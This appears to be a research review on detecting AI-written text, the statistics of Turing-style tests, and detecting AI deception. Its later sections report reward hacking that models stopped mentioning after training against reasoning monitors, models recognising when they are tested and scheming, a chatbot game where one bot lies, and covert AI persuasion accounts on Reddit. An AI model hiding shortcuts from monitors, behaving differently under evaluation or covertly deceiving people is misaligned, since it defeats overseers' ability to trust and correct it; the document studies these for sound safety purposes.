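GPT-4o also did badly with conversations. When Rathi and colleagues had it read the transcripts from their student experiment, it was significantly less accurate than either the live judges or the human readers. Like those readers, it labeled the informal version of GPT-4o human more often than it did the real people. None of these studies repeated that test with a 2026 model. The documents in the newer experiment averaged about 750 words, so its results may not carry over to short chats.

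### Naming the laboratory and the model

The o1-pro results suggest that judges can initially miss the features that distinguish a new model's text. Desai and colleagues tested whether models could identify which AI had written a text. They had 34 models from 11 laboratories write 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked five models, possibly including some of the 34, to name the author of each text without a list of candidates.

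Fable 5.2 named the right laboratory for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon did so for about 98%. In their explanations, these judges described Claude's stories as ending quietly, GPT's news articles as pointing out gaps in the evidence, and Gemini's as full of dramatic adjectives and people with default names. Such explanations may not reveal what decided a verdict, but different judges gave similar ones.

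The high scores come partly from a tendency to name famous laboratories. When Fable 5.2 answered "Anthropic", it was right only 51% of the time, because it also attributed many texts from smaller competitors to Anthropic. It named the right laboratory for only 35% of the texts from the other eight. However, this tendency can't explain how it told the three largest laboratories apart.

Naming the exact model was much harder. Fable 5.2 correctly identified the model for 64% of the texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. Opus 5.5 got none of those 1,792 right. Both usually named an older model from the same laboratory.

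The judges could hardly have identified the newest models by name, because their training data ended before those models had names. But Fable 5.2's data ran to June 2026, and it did no better with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, which came out in February and March, presumably because too little of their labelled writing had accumulated by then. So for some time after a model's release, probably many months, judges seem unable to connect its particular writing habits with its name.

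A judge doesn't need that connection to recognise a text as AI. Half of the 200 new stories contained prose by Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, both released weeks earlier, and the two judges were rarely wrong. Each was judging some of its own writing, which might have helped, but both gave GPT-6.1 Sol's stories higher AI scores than Opus 5.5's, so neither was simply recognising itself. The habits that new models share with older ones were apparently enough to identify their prose as AI.

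The style of a laboratory's models can also change quickly. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of Kimi K2.5's texts and 77% of K2.6's to their developer, Moonshot, but none of K3's. It and two other judges attributed nearly all of K3's texts to Claude. Desai and colleagues note that this fits Anthropic's accusation that Moonshot trained its models on Claude's output. K3's style no longer resembled that of earlier Moonshot models, but it did resemble that of another family the judges could recognize. A model with a style unlike any earlier AI's would be a harder test for the judges, and none of the 34 models clearly had such a style.

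### How far the figures can be trusted

The judges' main weakness was human writing that an AI had edited, as the accuracy for each kind of document shows.

| Judge | Human | AI ideas, human prose | AI | Human ideas, AI prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 100% | 100% | 97% | 79% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 99% | 76% | 95% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 86% | 56% | 90% | 53% |

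The last column counts a text as AI prose however little the AI changed. In one collection, the lightest edits changed a median of only 2% of the words. Most people would agree with a judge who called such a text human, but the researchers count that answer as wrong. Pangram's developers label a text as AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing, so Desai and colleagues left these documents out of Pangram's score. Fable 5.2 was about 98% accurate on purely human and purely AI texts, which is a better measure of what most people mean by telling human and AI writing apart.

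Kimi and DeepSeek are open-weight models, so anyone can download and run them, and no company can withdraw or alter a downloaded copy. For now, using them as judges means accepting more mistakes. Both did considerably worse than the best commercial models, and DeepSeek labeled 14% of the human documents as AI-written.

The evidence for recent news is weaker. Desai and colleagues collected 1,000 American articles from 10 and 11 November 2026, after every judge in that test had been released. The researchers didn't know who had written them, so they treated Pangram's verdicts as correct. Fable 5.2 flagged 95% of the articles that Pangram called AI and 1.8% of those it called human. Carbon flagged 78% and 0.5%. Carbon may have missed some writing by newer models, or Pangram may have been wrong. Even agreement with Pangram doesn't establish who wrote an article, because two detectors can make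 the same mistake.

One of the researchers works for Pangram's developer, which also let the project use the detector for free. The company benefits from the reported absence of false alarms and from having Pangram's verdicts treated as correct. But the main finding hardly helps its business, since GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well for $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

### A prize-winning story

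The low false positive rates matter because a wrong accusation can seriously harm a writer. In May 2026, the literary magazine *Granta* published the regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, including the Caribbean winner, "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. Six days later, according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies AI, wrote that the story appeared to be entirely AI-generated and called its success "a Turing Test of sorts". Other people ran parts of it through AI detectors, and according to Dawn's *Short story contest marred by ‘AI allegations’* (2026), some claimed that Nazir's photograph looked artificial.

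The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, spent a month investigating. According to *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026), the foundation interviewed all the regional winners and examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. It didn't use AI detectors, partly because of concerns about consent. It concluded that none of the winners had used AI to write their stories, and on 30 June Nazir won the overall prize. *Granta* nevertheless stopped publishing the winners.

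*Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) reports that when someone checked every winner since 2012 with Pangram, it flagged Nazir's story and two others. With five regional winners a year, the check covered about 75 stories. If the foundation is right, at least one of those flags was a false alarm, whereas Pangram 4.1 flagged none of the 9,687 human texts in the later benchmark. An older version of Pangram may explain part of the difference. An error rate measured on one mixture of texts also may not hold for another, such as literary fiction from the Caribbean.

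Kejera argues that detectors are biased against people who write non-standard English. The benchmark offers some evidence that current detectors don't have this bias, since its human texts include 657 essays by English learners. But a learner's essay is very different from a polished story by an experienced writer who deliberately uses a regional style.

A similar dispute followed in the autumn. The Zimbabwean author Simbarashe Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing, and *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had classified all of his story except a quoted poem as AI-generated. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that the organisers interviewed him, analysed the metadata of his drafts and cleared him. Some people asked whether Black authors were facing such accusations unfairly often. Two cases are too few to tell. In both, the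 evidence that cleared the writer was about how he had worked, which no judge could have seen in the finished text.

During the Commonwealth dispute, *Granta* asked Claude whether an AI had written Nazir's story, and many people mocked the magazine for it. Desai and colleagues reply that *Granta* was only a few months too early. The models have improved since then. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released that April, correctly judged the prose of 84% of the 860 documents, and Fable 5.2 later correctly judged 92% of them. However, high average accuracy doesn't settle an individual accusation, especially when a contest has thousands of entrants.

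The Commonwealth prize had more than 7,800 entries. Suppose that 5% of 7,800 entries were AI-written and that an AI judge flagged 95% of those, or about 370. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, it would probably also flag no more than one honest writer. With Fable 5.2's false positive rate of 1.8% on recent news, it would flag about 133, and more than a quarter of the flagged writers would be innocent. Organisers who don't know which rate applies to their entrants would need to look at drafts before acting on a flag.

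## Consequences for evaluating AI systems

Because a pass rate depends on the judges, the bare figure is hard to interpret without details of how the researchers got it.

### What a pass rate leaves out

The wording of the question can affect the result. In *Beyond pass or fail*, each judge read a short story about deception, irony or a similar social situation, then saw two correct answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by a GPT model. Half the judges had to pick the AI's answer and half the human's. These tasks are logically the same, since finding one answer identifies the other. But with GPT-5's answers, judges were right about 65% of the time when they looked for the AI and 55% when they looked for the human. A researcher who had asked only the second question would have thought GPT-5 much closer to indistinguishable from a human.

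Experience with chatbots made a difference here, unlike in the live conversation tests. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and judges used length to recognise them. GPT-5's answers were about as long as people's, yet many judges still relied on length. Frequent chatbot users who were looking for the AI relied more on punctuation and typing errors, which did distinguish GPT-5's answers. They were more accurate than other judges at this task, but not when looking for the human. Perhaps frequent use teaches people to stop relying on length when it no longer helps, though people who notice such details may also use chatbots more.

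A report that an AI system passed as human should describe the judges' experience with AI writing, any feedback they got, how much text they saw, the exact question they were asked, and the date of the test. It should also describe the humans in the comparison, including any instructions they got. It should give both the true and false positive rates, or the accuracy if judges had to choose between two sources.

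Some researchers already record part of this. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2 passed a three-party test in Finnish. Of the 66 people who registered, 18% said they used language models daily and another 65% said weekly or monthly. But only 36 people completed the experiment, which is too few to show much about indistinguishability.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equal

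With 36 verdicts, judges could be right 24 times (67%) and the result would still not differ significantly from chance at the usual 5% level. If researchers count every non-significant result as a pass, testing fewer people makes a system more likely to pass. Jones and Bergen's standard partly avoids this because they also require ELIZA to do significantly worse than 50%, which it probably wouldn't do in a very small sample.

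*SWE-Together* (2026), which tests AI coding agents in sessions where a language model plays the user, illustrates the problem. Four annotators compared sessions with real and simulated users, and they mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgments (95% confidence interval 40.5–51.6%). Because the interval includes 50%, the rate expected from guessing, the researchers call real and simulated users "generally indistinguishable to human evaluators". But the interval also includes 41%, which would mean that annotators are right 59% of the time. Participants in Kalashnikova and colleagues' study were that accurate, which was clearly better than chance.

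An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the researcher who wants to claim a pass. Before collecting data, the researcher decides how far from 50% accuracy can be and still count as negligible, say 5 percentage points. The data must then rule out both an accuracy of 55% or more and an accuracy of 45% or less. Testing each of these at the 5% level amounts to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between 45% and 55%. The annotators were right 54% of the time, so their interval is

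54% ± 1.645 × √(0.54 × 0.46 / 312) ≈ 54% ± 4.6%

or 49.4% to 58.6%. The simulated users fail the equivalence test with a margin of 5 points and pass it with a margin of 10. If the judgments were independent, the experiment supports the claim that annotators are right less than 60% of the time, which is worth knowing but is a weaker claim than indistinguishability.

To plan such a test, suppose that judges really are guessing and that the researcher wants an 80% chance of showing it with a 5-point margin. The number of verdicts needed is

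n = 0.25 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.05² ≈ 857

where 0.25 is the variance of a single guess, 1.645 comes from the 5% level, and 1.282 leaves a 10% risk of missing the margin on each side. The table gives approximate numbers for other margins, and for judges who are slightly better than guessing.

| Margin | Verdicts needed if true accuracy is 50% | Verdicts needed if true accuracy is 52% |
|---|---|---|
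| 10 points | 215 | 250 |
| 5 points | 860 | 1,720 |
| 3 points | 2,380 | 15,400 |

All these numbers hold only if verdicts are independent, but some judges are better than others, so verdicts from the same judge tend to be right or wrong together. If each judge gives m verdicts and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the required number of verdicts is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 verdicts per judge and an invented correlation of 0.05, that factor is 1.95, so the requirement rises from 857 verdicts to about 1,670, from 84 judges. The four annotators averaged 78 judgments each. With the same correlation, their 312 judgments would carry only as much information as 64 independent ones.

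Turing's original standard takes even more games to test, because it compares interrogators' error rates with a machine and with a man, and both rates are uncertain. In the 37 games that Temtsin and colleagues ran with a man imitating a woman, the confidence interval for the interrogators' accuracy was 28–59%. The researchers therefore couldn't tell whether this standard differs from simple guessing, though they still recommend it as closer to what Turing wanted. If both error rates are near 50%, showing that they are within 10 percentage points of each other would take about 430 games with a machine and 430 with a man.

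Even a large equivalence test run in 2026 can show only that judges' accuracy was close to chance at that time. Finding out whether the same output would still pass in 2031 requires testing it again.

### Testing the same output again

The most direct way to measure decay is to store a set of AI and human texts and have new judges assess them every year. Nobody seems to have done this with human judges. In the closest attempt, *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) showed various AI models 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and asked which conversation in each pair had a human witness.

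A 2023 version of GPT-4 was right 48% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-5.1 and 78% for Claude Opus 4.6. The commercial detector GPTZero did best, at 89%. Newer AI models are therefore generally better judges of short chats as well as of the longer documents that Desai and colleagues used. However, some small recent models did no better than guessing. The table shows how much a persona prompt still helped the AI witnesses.

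| Judge | Correct when the AI had no persona | Correct when the AI had a persona | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human interrogators | 69% | 40% | 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% | 78% |

The people in the first row were under time pressure and judged conversations they had just held themselves, so the comparison with AI models reading transcripts is not quite fair. Hager and colleagues also point out that the best judges were released after the AI witnesses, so their training data may include writing by those witnesses. This would be a problem for a measure of general ability, but it is one of the ways a pass decays. Anyone can submit a new judge's verdicts to the benchmark's public leaderboard, so it could show further decay over the next few years.

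A version with human judges would have to separate changes in the judges from changes in human writing. Suppose researchers test judges on AI and human texts in 2027, store the texts, and recruit new judges in 2032. Some of the new judges would compare the old AI texts with the 2027 human texts, and others would compare them with new human texts. If the first group does better than the 2027 judges did, people have learned to tell the texts apart. If the two 2032 groups differ, human writing has changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 55%, the researchers would need about 1,600 independent verdicts in each year. They should also keep the texts private, because a developer could use published ones to train a model to be harder to detect. Hager and colleagues mention this risk for their own benchmark.

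Keeping the same judges and changing the AI model tests whether newer models are harder to recognise. Russell and colleagues did this when their five experienced readers judged texts by GPT-4o and then by o1-pro. But judges learn between rounds, which can hide an improvement in the models. To detect this learning, evaluators can store extra texts by the first model, mix some unseen ones into every later round, and check whether the judges get better at recognising them.

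A test with feedback can give an early indication of decay. Researchers would tell judges the right answer after each verdict and report how many labelled examples the judges needed to reach a stated accuracy. The learning curve estimated from the Czech experiment reaches 70% after about 13 pairs. If another system's judges also started near 50% but needed 500 pairs to reach 70%, its pass would probably last much longer in ordinary use, a difference that a single pass rate would not show.

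### Automatic judges

An automatic judge can help estimate how much difference between human and AI answers remains for people to discover. *Beyond pass or fail* trained a simple classifier on 12 features of the answers, such as length, punctuation and typing errors. It separated the human answer from GPT-4's in 98% of pairs and from GPT-5's in 92.5%. Under Sadasivan and colleagues' limit on detectors, the second figure implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.6 between single answers by people and by GPT-5. People looking for the human answer did only slightly better than guessing, so most of this difference remained for them to learn.

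No automatic judge is best at everything. When the AI witness was ELIZA, GPTZero was right only 59% of the time, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were right every time. GPTZero presumably did badly because its developers trained it to recognise language models, and ELIZA isn't one. People can still be much better than automatic judges at recognising machines in spoken dialogue. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judged correctly whether a dialogue involved a machine 73% of the time, compared with an average of 45% for nine AI models and 63% for the best of them. A researcher who relied only on these models would have badly underestimated a difference that people could hear. Automatic judges can show that a difference exists, but if they fail to find one, that is only weak evidence that there is none.

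Developers of simulated users now regularly rely on such judges. Simulated users are AI models that play the customer or student when developers test another AI system, because thousands of conversations with real people would be slow and expensive. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), GPT-4o sees one conversation with a real user and one with a simulated user and has to pick the real one. It judges each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the ideal result is 50%. Using the same judge each time makes different simulators comparable. But GPT-4o was a poor judge of the student chats in Rathi and colleagues' experiment, so a score of 50% from it would be weak evidence that simulated users resemble real ones.

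Simulated users are still far from indistinguishable from real ones. In *MIMESIS* (2026), a judge's accuracy at telling them apart was 42.3 points away from 50% for Claude Opus 5 and 38.7 points away for the best simulator the researchers trained. This measure ignores whether the judge was mostly right or mostly wrong, but either way the real and simulated conversations differ a great deal. The commercial models imitated users' style more closely than the specially trained ones did, but they were easier to tell from real users. *MirrorBench* (2026) also found that simulators that fool a judge don't necessarily match people's vocabulary. A general score for human-likeness can therefore depend heavily on what the benchmark's designers chose to measure.

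Developers can also train a model to score well with a fixed judge. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes simulators trained with a reward for seeming human. If the judge that supplied the reward also grades the simulator, a high score may show only that the simulator has learned what that judge overlooks. The researchers also asked 360 people to choose between real and simulated responses, a sensible check because those people had no part in the training.

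### Tests with terms fixed in advance

To avoid arguments about what counts as a pass, people sometimes agree on the terms years ahead. In 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), the winner chooses which charity receives the $20,000 stake.

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each chat for two hours with the computer and for two hours with each of three people, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human. The computer passes only if at least two judges call it human and its median rank equals or exceeds that of at least two of the people.

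Two hours with one witness is far longer than in any of the recent experiments, but three judges are too few to exclude luck. Suppose that each judge has a 70% chance of recognising the computer. The probability that it fools at least two of them is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 0.22

so a machine that judges usually recognise would meet the first condition more than a fifth of the time. A machine that they couldn't distinguish from a person might also fail. If judges called people and the computer human half the time, it would miss this condition in half of all trials. Each session has at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. Kurzweil can also call for extra sessions before 2029 if he finds the money, and a pass in any of them would win him the bet.

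The bet's rules fix the length of the interviews but leave the choice of judges to a three-member committee, which must use "its best judgment". They neither require judges to know about AI nor exclude those who do. The committee's choice could decide the bet, though this may have seemed a minor detail in 2002. By 2029, the committee will be able to choose between people who edit AI prose for a living and people who hardly ever read it.

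Kurzweil declined to claim victory when Eugene Goostman supposedly passed the Turing test in 2014, and said he expected many more dubious claims. The bet is still open, and its final session is due in 2029. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) asked users of the forecasting website Metaculus how the bet would end, and in October 2025 they gave an AI an 85% chance of passing in time.

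Another forecasting question, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), concerns a test that also lasts at least two hours but has much better prepared judges. The judges and the human witnesses must have an expert-level understanding of contemporary AI and its failures, and all of them must try to expose the machine. The word "contemporary" is useful because it requires the judges' knowledge to keep up with the systems. In October 2025, forecasters estimated that an AI would first pass the test in May 2029.

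The pass mark is lenient. At least half of the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human witnesses. With five human witnesses, the AI passes if half of the judges name a person as the most likely impostor. The other half could all correctly name the AI, whereas only one judge in six would do so by guessing. Passing would still be impressive, but it would not show that the AI is indistinguishable from humans, because expert judges could identify it three times as often as they would by chance.

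Fixing a test's terms also helps little if the test stops running. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that began in 1991, offered a silver medal to a program that could fool half the judges in a three-party test. No program had won it when the contest ended in 2019. The Metaculus question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) closed in March 2025 with the result "Ambiguous".

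Rahimov and colleagues prefer to let the test evolve with AI. They suggest longer conversations, internet access, and judges experienced in detecting language models. This is a good way to find the weaknesses of the latest systems, but if the test gets harder every year, researchers can no longer tell from a falling pass rate whether the judges have learned. They could repeat a small part of the old test alongside the new one to keep the results comparable.

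### What ordinary judges can tell us

All of this makes testing more expensive, and for some purposes a simple test with ordinary judges is the right one. A bank that wants to know how many of its customers would mistake an AI for a human employee should test untrained people like its current customers. Experienced readers would make the risk look smaller than it is. If customers later get better at recognising the AI, the result will still have been correct for its date, and fraudsters could have exploited the customers' inexperience in the meantime. The same is true for a company that wants to know whether clients would notice if a chatbot replaced its staff this year.

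Turing asked for no more than this, since he specified an average interrogator and a jury without experts. A much stronger judge could also make the test pointless. The classifier recognised GPT-5's answers largely by their dense punctuation and lack of typing errors. Failing the test for typing too carefully doesn't show that a machine is unintelligent or unable to deceive anyone.

This defence seems right for questions about what people currently believe. But a pass with ordinary judges can't show that AI output is the same as human output, or that the system will still pass next year. It is also poor evidence that the system can do a particular job, and researchers can usually measure that ability directly.

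Simulated users are meant to help developers find out how good an AI assistant is. *SimulatorArena* therefore also measures whether assistants get similar ratings with simulated and real users. *MirrorBench* reports that *SimulatorArena*'s simulators ranked assistants in much the same order as people did in maths tutoring and document writing. Odd punctuation need not make a simulator worse at this job, but being too patient with a bad assistant could, even if the simulator fooled every annotator.

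Forecasting is a clearer case, because later events show who was right. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals' lead fell from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. The questions change every season, so these scores aren't perfectly comparable either. But a correct forecast stays correct after readers learn to recognise the bot's prose, whereas a bot that once passed as human may then fail. The summer lead was far from statistically significant, and Wilson concludes only that there is too little evidence to confirm that the professionals were really ahead.

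## Consequences for detecting deception by AI systems

A fraudster's chatbot may pretend to be a bank employee, and learning to recognise AI writing can protect people from it. A coding assistant may report that a program passed tests that the assistant never ran. Recognising AI writing is unlikely to help in this case, because the user already knows that the assistant is an AI.

A tell distinguishes AI output from human output, but a user who already knows that an AI is answering needs to distinguish its honest answers from its misleading ones. Suppose the model uses "rather than" in 80% of each. A user who distrusts every answer containing the phrase will catch 80% of the misleading answers but also reject 80% of the honest ones, which is no better than guessing. The user needs a feature that differs between the two kinds of answer, or enough knowledge of the subject to see that an answer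 is wrong.

There is a little evidence that the two abilities go together. Loth and colleagues found that people who were familiar with fake news were better at recognising both AI-written news texts and fake ones, with a correlation of 0.29 for the fake ones. But these people may just have been more careful readers, and none of them was talking to an AI that was trying to mislead them.

### How well people detect lies

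People are poor at detecting lies by other people. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 judges who had no special training or aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, calling 47% of the lies deceptive but also 39% of the true statements. Police officers and detectives do no better than students, even though they deal with liars in their work, whereas some people who edit AI text for a living recognise it almost perfectly.

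*Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) compared two explanations for why people are poor at detecting lies. Judges may rely on the wrong signs, in which case training could help a lot, or liars may behave so much like honest people that there is little to learn. The evidence gave more support to the second explanation. Larger differences between the behavior of liars and honest people improve accuracy more than teaching judges which signs are valid.

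Detecting written lies seems to involve the same problem. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) tested programs that had recognised lies well in other collections of texts. They did little better than chance on arguments whose writers were deceptive in arguing against their own beliefs, rather than in getting facts wrong. The programs' earlier success had probably come from quirks of those other collections.

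### Two chatbots, one of them allowed to lie

Lies by AI models might be easier to detect than lies by people. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game at an Italian science festival. Players questioned two chatbots, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, about a fictional incident, such as an offensive email sent from the festival's account. They knew that one chatbot was allowed to lie and the other had to tell the truth. After asking each chatbot at most four questions, they chose which one to switch off.

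Players chose correctly in 56.6% of 415 games. The conversion used earlier for pairs of texts gives an equivalent accuracy of about 55% for judging chatbots one at a time. That is almost the same as the 54% in Bond and DePaulo's analysis, although the lies here came from a machine.

The chatbots' answers contained more information than the players used.

| Feature of the answers | Truthful chatbot | Deceptive chatbot |
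|---|---|---|
| Average length | 75.1 words | 70.7 words |
| Answers with a hedging word such as "perhaps" | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Questions back to the player, per answer | 0.12 | 0.36 |

A simple classifier based on these features and the use of ellipses was right 75.6% of the time. Most players focused on the chatbots' claims. They often asked both chatbots nearly the same question or asked about details of the case, but neither strategy made them more accurate. Players who accused a chatbot directly were right in 50.6% of games, compared with 60.2% for the others, though this difference could be due to chance.

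The classifier had an unfair advantage because it learned from labelled examples of the same three stories. Its score therefore shows what a well-trained judge could learn about this particular game. Candussio and colleagues didn't know how much experience the players had with chatbots, so they couldn't tell whether frequent users did better.

It is also unclear how closely deception in the game resembles a model misleading its real users. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model in a fictional scenario may only be playing a deceptive character, without trying to make anyone believe something false. GPT-4.1 may have hedged and asked questions back because that is how it portrays a suspect, and an assistant hiding a mistake in a spreadsheet might do neither.

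The game told players at the end which chatbot had lied. Ordinary users know that a chatbot's answers are written by AI, but they are seldom told which ones are misleading. In interviews for *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), one person said that a chatbot's personal question had "crossed a line and made me uncomfortable" but didn't call it manipulative. Others assumed that odd behaviour was just how such systems work.

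Automatic lie detectors can provide some of the missing information, but people don't make full use of them. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants who saw the verdicts of an accurate detector reached an AUROC of 0.76. The detector alone reached 0.90, so they would have done better to accept all its verdicts. With a detector barely better than chance, their AUROC was 0.57.

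### When training removes the sign but not the behaviour

Any sign of deception that people or programs learn may stop working when the model changes. One experienced reader's rules for recognising AI articles failed on o1-pro as a side effect of a change in style. A sign can also disappear because developers train the model against it, and the behaviour it revealed may continue.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, or have another model read it, to look for misconduct. For example, a model may write that it will make a program pass the tests without solving the problem. Such shortcuts are called reward hacking, because they earn a high reward during training without doing what the developer wanted.

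Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

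If the number of shortcuts had also increased by 26%, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them silent, there would have been 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, while a monitor that counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement.

This was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But in another comparable Google run, where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* had found in 2025 that strong training against a monitor of this kind can teach a model to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat.

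Developers can make this mistake without noticing. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic has also accidentally applied such pressure to written reasoning more than once. Redwood Research adds that punishing the shortcuts developers notice may leave those that are harder to see. Without a measure that played no part in training, developers therefore can't tell whether a falling rate of detected misconduct reflects less misconduct or misconduct that is harder to detect.

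A stronger judge doesn't remove this problem. AI models recognise AI prose far better than they did two years ago, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can only detect what that reasoning contains.

### When the model is the judge

Developers also test for deception by putting a model in an invented situation where it could cheat or lie and watching what it does. The result is informative only if the model would behave the same way in real use. If the model can tell it is being tested, it may behave better than usual, or it may behave worse because it infers that nobody will get hurt. Test designers therefore need tests that the model can't distinguish from real use.

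In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues built the first large benchmark for models' ability to tell tests from real use. Models classified 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as one or the other. The best of nine models reached an AUROC of 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts in which an AI used tools to carry out tasks.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. All 12 models did well above chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest AUROC, 0.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 the highest, 0.89. Under Sadasivan and colleagues' limit, 0.89 implies a total variation distance between the test and real transcripts of at least

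1 − √(1 − 2 × 0.39) ≈ 0.53

so these tests were quite a poor imitation of real use.

Within each company's models, the newest always had the highest score. This suggests that tests decay, since a test that seems real to one model may not seem real to its successor. The evidence is limited because the comparison covers only two or three models from each company. Anthropic's improvement also runs from its small Haiku model to its large Opus model, so some of it may come from size. Scores from the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable because their transcripts differ.

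Which model wrote the answers in a transcript also affected the judgments, although this had nothing to do with testing. Every model rated conversations with Claude as more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini models. If the real conversations in a benchmark come mostly from one company's models, the style of those models can raise or lower a judge's score. Li and colleagues tried replacing the last part of a real conversation with new answers from another model, but the original model's influence remained even after they had replaced the last nine messages.

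Li and colleagues asked the models whether they were looking at a test, and chose the questions that worked best for each model. They regard the resulting scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided it answers honestly. Models do sometimes notice without being asked. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. A model's silence is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed, because models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time.

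Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered the parts of a model's internal activity associated with recognising tests, and the model's safety-related behaviour changed. Recognising a test can therefore affect the results.

Test designers can sometimes identify what makes a test recognizable. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* examined guesses about who had written various prompts. The guesses very often named an AI safety researcher for prompts from MASK, a widely used honesty test, but seldom for prompts from real use. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a recognition score beside every safety result. The score would need updating for each new model.

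### A covert experiment on Reddit

In the clearest example of undetected impersonation, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months. Users gave them 137 "deltas", the forum's award for comments that change someone's view.

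The forum's moderators learned of the experiment in April 2025 because the researchers told them (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). Reddit said it hadn't known about it either (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The university told 404 Media that the results would not be published.

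Reddit's automatic spam filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts (62%), hiding their posts from other users, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. But the filters look for spam, so they may have reacted to how the accounts behaved rather than to whether an AI wrote the comments. Judging the filters' accuracy would also require knowing how many human accounts they hide by mistake.

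The experiment didn't test whether the forum's users could recognise the comments as AI, because nobody asked them to try. The small study of text chats with 21 women suggests that people are much less likely to spot an AI when they aren't looking for one.

Once people know about such accounts, they may start to suspect everyone. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether the forum's users would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. Jones, one of the San Diego researchers, told UC San Diego that people who meet strangers online "should be much less confident" that they are talking to a human.

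### How often an accusation is right

Doubt about strangers in general is a poor reason to accuse any one of them. Suppose that 1% of a forum's 10,000 accounts are AI, and that a moderator has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, better than most people in the reading studies. The moderator will flag 90 of the 100 AI accounts and 495 of the 9,900 human ones. The share of accusations that are right is

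90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

so more than five in six of the accused are human. The table shows how this share changes with the number of AI accounts and the false positive rate, always with a true positive rate of 90%.

| Share of accounts that are AI | False positive rate 5% | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 10% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

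Learning which humans write like an AI would help this moderator much more than learning to catch more AI accounts. Even catching every AI account would raise the share of correct accusations only from 15% to 17%. But identifying the humans who write like an AI gets harder as people adopt phrases from chatbots.

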